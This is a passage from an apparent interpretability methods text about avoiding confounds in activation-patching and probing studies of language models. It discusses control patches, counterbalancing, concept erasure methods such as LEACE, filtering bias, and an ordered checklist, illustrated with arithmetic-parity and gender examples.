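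Okamoto and Sarti (2026) studied a conversation partner's expertise as the target property in *Encoded Early, Used Late*. They generated 28 conversations between characters at four levels, from high-school student to professor, and patched Llama-3.3-70B by adding the difference between its activations in two conversations. They then measured how far the patch moved a last-layer probe's output towards the new partner's level, on a scale where 1 is a full shift. The effect was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40.

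Their study has three controls:

- In the null control, the source and target were the same conversation. The added difference was therefore exactly zero, and so was the effect.
- In the recovery control, they patched the layer that the probe reads. The average effect was 1.01, close to the 1 that a correct procedure should give.
- In the norm-matched random control, they added a vector of the same length in a random direction. The effect showed no comparable rise with depth, and its intervals were much wider.

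The null and recovery controls mainly check the code. A more informative null would patch between two different conversations with the same expertise levels, since those differ in wording but not in the target. The random control rules out that any vector of that length has the same effect, but it is a weak test. The model's activations have 8,192 entries, so a random vector's component along any given direction is typically only 1/√8192, or about 1%, of its length. It will mostly miss the directions that the probe reads. Activations from unrelated prompts would be a stronger control because they are more likely to vary along directions that matter.

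The patches could move the probe's output almost completely while leaving the model's next-token probabilities nearly unchanged. Okamoto and Sarti report a KL divergence of only around 10⁻⁸ between the patched and unpatched distributions.

### What a source control leaves open

A source control can show that the content of a patch matters, but not whether that content is the target or the nuisance variable. Suppose the patch from "36 + 48 = 84" changes the logit difference by 5.0, while patches of noise, zeros and a sentence about the weather each change it by 0.2. The clean activation clearly supplies something the controls lack, but they lack both a true statement and an even answer, so parity could account for the whole effect.

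A source prompt that shares the target but changes everything else is more useful. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches attention heads from prompts that follow the same rule as the matching source but use different random tokens. Any behaviour this patch restores must depend on information the two sets of tokens share, such as the rule. The study also patches randomly chosen heads at the same positions to check that the effect is specific to the heads it identified.

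For the arithmetic example, the researcher could patch activations from the true, odd statement "12 + 19 = 31" into "36 + 48 = 85". If this changes the logit difference by about 1.5, as patching from "36 + 49 = 85" did, the effect of truth doesn't depend on those particular numbers. Patching from the false, even statement "12 + 19 = 32" would test whether the 3.5-logit effect attributed to parity also holds with different numbers.

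## Repairing a dataset and ordering the checks

Control patches can measure how much of an effect comes from a confound, but a researcher who finds the confound before patching can often remove it from the dataset. Every repair limits the dataset in some way, usually by reducing the number of prompts, narrowing the range of sentences or changing the question that the dataset can answer.

### Minimal edits

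The most direct repair is to rewrite each pair so that its two sentences differ in fewer ways. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) did this when adapting an existing set of grammar tests for patching. The original test of subject-verb agreement included "The author near the senators is good" and "The authors near the senator are good". In a patching pair, the second noun would be a confound, because it changes from plural to singular whenever the subject changes from singular to plural. *CausalGym* instead paired "The author near the senators" with "The authors near the senators", which require "is" and "are" respectively.

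Some researchers generated sentence pairs from templates, varying only the words in the slot under study. The two versions of that slot can have different numbers of tokens, so they aligned activations at the last token of each slot. This alignment doesn't equalise the prompts' lengths, so if the clean prompts tend to be longer, a researcher still needs replacements with equal token counts.

Requiring minimal edits narrows the range of language a dataset can cover. Arora and colleagues dropped two tests because they could not generate pairs in which both sentences were grammatical, and requiring equal token counts narrows the range further. Minimal edits also can't separate two properties of the same token. For example, changing 84 to 85 is the smallest possible edit, but it changes both the statement's truth and the number's parity.

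### Counterbalancing

Counterbalancing makes each word, or each value of a nuisance variable, equally common in clean and corrupted prompts. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a test of language understanding, no single word should give any information about the label. They also provide a statistical test. If a word occurs in n prompts and a share p of these are clean, then

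z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25/n)

and a large z means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the imbalance. The threshold has to be strict because the researcher tests many words. With 500 words and an overall error rate of 1%, z must exceed about 4.1, so the test flags a word that occurs in 100 prompts only if at least 71 of them are clean.

Words that appear in both members of a pair are balanced automatically, so only the differing words need testing. The test is weak for rare words. In the confounded arithmetic dataset, where each answer might occur only once or twice, the test would detect nothing unless the researcher included "even" as a feature.

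*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) shows that word pairs can still predict the label after every word is balanced. In its example, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once in each class, yet a classifier can get all four right by memorising the pairs. It would then misjudge "not very good" because it has learned that "very good" is positive.

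Balancing word pairs, then triples and so on, eventually removes the target too. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text leaves nothing in the text that predicts the label. In a patching dataset, the same prompt would have to be both clean and corrupted. The researcher therefore has to decide which combinations are nuisances. In the balanced arithmetic dataset, one nuisance is the mismatch in parity between a false answer and its operands.

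A related repair is to choose a label that no single word determines, as in the experiment that combined sentiment with negation. This removes the easiest shortcut, but it also changes what the experiment tests. A model may need components for "not terrible" that it doesn't need for "wonderful", or it may fail on the harder prompts. For some targets, such as whether a text is in French, such a label would no longer measure the target.

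### Several corruptions and held-out templates

Using more than one kind of corruption can show what a component responds to. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words. Replacing both words at random reveals the components involved, but not which word each one depends on. Replacing one word at a time shows that the head depends on "Nobel", because its output changes when only "Nobel" is replaced but not when only "Peace" is.

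In the arithmetic example, a researcher could make a true statement false by changing either the printed answer or an operand. If an effect appears with only one of these corruptions, it may depend on which number changed. Finding it with both is better evidence, unless the corruptions share a confound. For example, changing either number by one always gives the answer the wrong parity.

Each extra corruption requires another set of patching runs, and the results can be hard to reconcile. The study of rare and common tokens in Pythia models showed that finding different components does not necessarily indicate a confound.

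Holding out whole templates tests whether a result depends on a particular sentence structure. Arora and colleagues used 400 training examples and 100 separate test examples for each task, but both sets came from the same template, so a method that had learned a quirk of the template could still do well on the test set. Training on "36 + 48 = 84" and testing on "The sum of 36 and 48 is 84" would be a harder test, though it would not expose a parity confound if the true answers were even in both templates. Holding out templates also requires the researcher to write several of them and leaves fewer pairs for training. If a method fails on the new template, it may have relied on a quirk of the old one, or the model may process the two structures differently.

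### Erasing the nuisance from the activations

If the prompts can't be changed, a researcher might try to remove the nuisance variable from the activations. Linear concept erasure does this by equalising the average activations of the variable's classes, so that a logistic probe can't beat a constant guess on the data used for fitting. *LEACE* gives the linear edit that achieves this with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. A nonlinear classifier or a later part of the model may still recover the variable.

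Erasure can also damage the target if the two are correlated. Consider an activation with just two entries, t and n. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the second is 1 for an even answer and −1 for an odd one. Half the statements are true and half are even, and the correlation between t and n is c. The covariance of the activation with parity is then (c, 1), which includes truth unless c is zero. LEACE has to remove this whole direction, and it turns (t, n) into

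(t − c·n, 0)

With a correlation of 0.6, 80% of the even statements are true and 80% of the odd ones are false.

| Statement | Share of dataset | First entry before | First entry after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, even | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
| True, odd | 10% | 1 | 1.6 |
| False, even | 10% | −1 | −1.6 |
| False, odd | 40% | −1 | −0.4 |

Even and odd statements now both average zero, so a logistic probe for parity does no better than a constant guess. But the gap between the averages for true and false statements has shrunk from 2 to 1.28. In the confounded dataset, where c is 1, every first entry would become zero, which would remove the information about truth as well as parity.

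The table shows a second problem. Among true statements, the value is 0.4 for even answers and 1.6 for odd ones, so we can still read parity from the value if we know that a statement is true. He et al. prove that this conflict arises whenever a binary target and a binary nuisance variable are correlated. In that case, no edit can equalise the nuisance averages both across the whole dataset and within each target class while preserving a linear signal for the target.

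They saw the same problem in embeddings of chest X-rays. The target was a collapsed lung, and the nuisance variable was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among images with the same diagnosis. The erasure had seemed to work because a classifier that saw only the embeddings predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis alone did.

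He and colleagues therefore propose erasing only the differences within each target class. In the two-entry example, this turns (t, n) into (t, c·t). Truth stays at 1 or −1, and the second entry now depends only on truth, so parity can't be predicted from the activation any better than from truth alone. On the X-rays, their method recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that LEACE had lost, and the tube was about as hard to detect within each diagnosis as with LEACE. The method needs examples of all four combinations, so it can't fix a dataset in which every true statement is even.

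An alternative is to require the edit to preserve the target's covariance with the activations. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, tested this on Llama models' choice between "he" and "she" when continuing a sentence about a profession. They wanted to remove the influence of stereotypes ("plumber") and keep that of words with a definite gender ("waitress"). In Llama 3 8B, a one-unit increase in the factual gender score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 19.0. The factor was 7.7 after LEACE and 13.4 after their method. Both methods reduced the factor for stereotypes from about 4.0 to below 1.

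The same method raised the factual factor in Llama 2 13B from 20.2 to 33.2, so preserving a covariance doesn't guarantee unchanged behaviour. Holsteg and colleagues also report that the method sometimes fails in middle layers, where many patching studies look for the target. The method has no solution if the target and the nuisance variable always coincide.

Even when the labels are uncorrelated, the model may represent the two properties in overlapping directions. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes how this overlap limits linear edits. If the directions have a cosine similarity of ρ, deleting one by orthogonal projection leaves √(1 − ρ²) of the other's length, or 60% at a similarity of 0.8. A different linear edit can delete one direction and preserve the target's exactly, but it has to amplify part of the activation by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.7 at a similarity of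 0.8 and 7.1 at 0.99. New prompts in which truth and parity vary independently are a better repair when a researcher can write them, and they also provide the necessary data for fitting an eraser.

### How filtering can introduce a confound

Researchers often discard pairs for which the model's output barely changes, since a small gap makes recovery unstable. Discarding these pairs can unbalance a dataset that was originally balanced.

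Suppose a dataset has 2,000 arithmetic pairs, half with an even true answer and half with an odd one. Truth raises the model's logit difference by 4 on average, and an even answer raises it by 1.5. The average gap between clean and corrupted prompts is 5.5 when the true answer is even, because the two effects add up, and 2.5 when it is odd, because they oppose each other. A filter that requires a gap above 3 might keep 900 pairs with an even true answer and 300 with an odd one. Because the filter keeps more of the pairs in which parity helps produce the expected result, 75% of the clean prompts now have even true answers, and parity alone predicts the label with 75% accuracy.

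Gardner and colleagues derive the general formula for a similar process, in which people who build a dataset tend to reject examples that combine a certain word with a certain label. If they reject these with probability r and keep the others, the share of the word's remaining examples with the favoured label becomes

1 / (2 − r)

In the arithmetic example, the filter keeps the second kind of pair a third as often as the first. This corresponds to r = 2/3 and gives the same 75%. Generating more pairs doesn't help, because the same filter produces the same imbalance.

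In a study of error detection in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model, filtering removed more than half of the generated pairs. The study cut off the model's own solutions to maths problems about halfway and changed the last number before the cut to introduce an error. Its metric was based on the logits of words such as "Wait" and "But", which often begin a correction. The study kept only pairs with an average logit difference above 3, which left roughly 21,000 of about 49,000.

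The retained pairs may differ from the rejected ones in ways that nobody checked. Their errors might be larger, closer to the cut or more surprising in context, and the results could depend on any of these properties. The procedure carries this risk, though the study reports that other thresholds made no significant difference to the direction it found in the activations. Even without a confound, the retained pairs cover errors that the model reacts to strongly, so the results may not apply to errors it barely reacts to.

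To check a filter, a researcher can compare the text baseline before and after filtering, and train a second text classifier to distinguish retained pairs from rejected ones. If the filter has left unequal numbers of pairs with even and odd true answers, sampling the same number of each restores the balance but discards more data. The researcher can also report raw changes in the logit difference for the unfiltered pairs to show whether the result depends on the filter.

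Schwartz and Stanovsky describe adversarial filtering, a repair in which dataset builders remove the examples that a model solves easily. They argue that stronger models keep finding subtler cues. On SWAG, a filtered dataset of everyday situations, the best score was initially 59%, but a later model reached 86%. A researcher who removes every pair that a text classifier gets right will lower that classifier's score by construction, so they need to test the repaired dataset with a different classifier and new pairs.

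### An ordered procedure

The table combines the checks and repairs into one sequence. The order is a proposal and not an established standard.

| Step | Decision | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the target and the nuisance variables | Can the target change while each nuisance variable stays the same? If not, narrow the claim. | The intended claim, the list of nuisance variables and the tokens that should differ |
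| 2. Check the text | Does anything besides the intended change predict the label? If so, plan a repair. | The text baseline for each set of features, the folds, and the number of pairs before and after filtering |
| 3. Probe | Do the early layers separate the classes, and is the target a matter of wording? If the answers are yes and no, plan a repair. | The whole depth curve for each position, with its sampling error and controls |
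| 4. Repair | Which repair removes the confound at an acceptable cost? If none does, limit the claim to the combined difference. | Every change, the pairs lost, and how retained pairs differ from rejected ones |
| 5. Probe again | Has the confound gone, and has a new one appeared? If either check fails, return to step 4. | The curves before and after the repair, and results on prompts where cue and target disagree |
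| 6. Patch | Is there an effect at the chosen layers and positions? If not, report a null result for those places only. | The direction of patching, the metric, raw changes as well as recovery, and every layer tried |
| 7. Run controls | Does a nuisance-only pair or an unrelated source reproduce the effect? If so, reduce or drop the claim about the target. | The separate and joint effects, with their uncertainty |
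| 8. Interpret | Which explanations are still compatible with all the results? | The final claim, the nuisance variables that remain untested and any departure from the plan |

In the confounded arithmetic dataset, parity should show up at steps 2 and 3, and counterbalancing the answers removes its effect on the probe's layer 0 score. If accuracy still rises within the next few blocks, the researcher should suspect the parity mismatch, return to step 4, and replace the off-by-one errors with off-by-two errors. The patching result is worth dividing into its parts only after these repairs.

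Repeating steps 4 and 5 many times may produce a dataset on which one particular probe happens to fail. The researcher can detect this by setting some pairs aside, applying the same repairs to them, and probing them only once.

### Whether to check before patching

One reason to check a dataset before patching is that the checks take less compute. A text classifier doesn't need the model, and probing 500 pairs takes 1,000 runs. Patching each of those pairs at 32 layers and 15 positions takes 500 × 32 × 15 = 240,000 runs, although fast approximations can reduce this greatly. More importantly, early checks leave less room for reinterpretation. A researcher who has already seen a clear peak at layer 15 has an incentive to decide that a difference in length is harmless.

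Patching early also has advantages, because some confounds become visible only in the results. Researchers studying arithmetic errors found the number-matching shortcut by examining the attention heads that patching had identified, and a list of nuisance variables written in advance might not have included that shortcut. Early patching can save work too, since a nuisance variable with no effect on the output may not need a repair.

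A strict threshold would also do harm. If researchers rejected every dataset with a text baseline above 60%, they could not study how a model represents French, and they would have to discard the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts, which differ only in the intended way. The decisions in the table therefore depend on the target rather than on a fixed score.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small variations between prompts for exploratory patching, which generates hypotheses, and a wide range of prompts for confirmatory patching, which tests them. He et al. similarly divided a dataset of face photographs, forming their hypotheses on 20% of the people and leaving the other 80% unused until the main experiment. A patching study could divide its templates the same way, but holding out data protects only against patterns that arise by chance. If the same procedure generated both parts, a confound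 will be in both, so the researcher has to repair the held-out part before using it.

Much of the disagreement about the order of the checks disappears if we separate running a patch from interpreting it. Overwriting an activation is an intervention, so we can conclude that the new activation changed the output even if the prompts are confounded. We need the checks to claim that it did so because it represents truth. Exploratory patching can therefore begin at any time, though the text check takes so little work that there is little reason to postpone it. Researchers should complete the repairs and controls before making the causal interpretation, and should report in the published study any nuisance variables they added after seeing the exploratory results.
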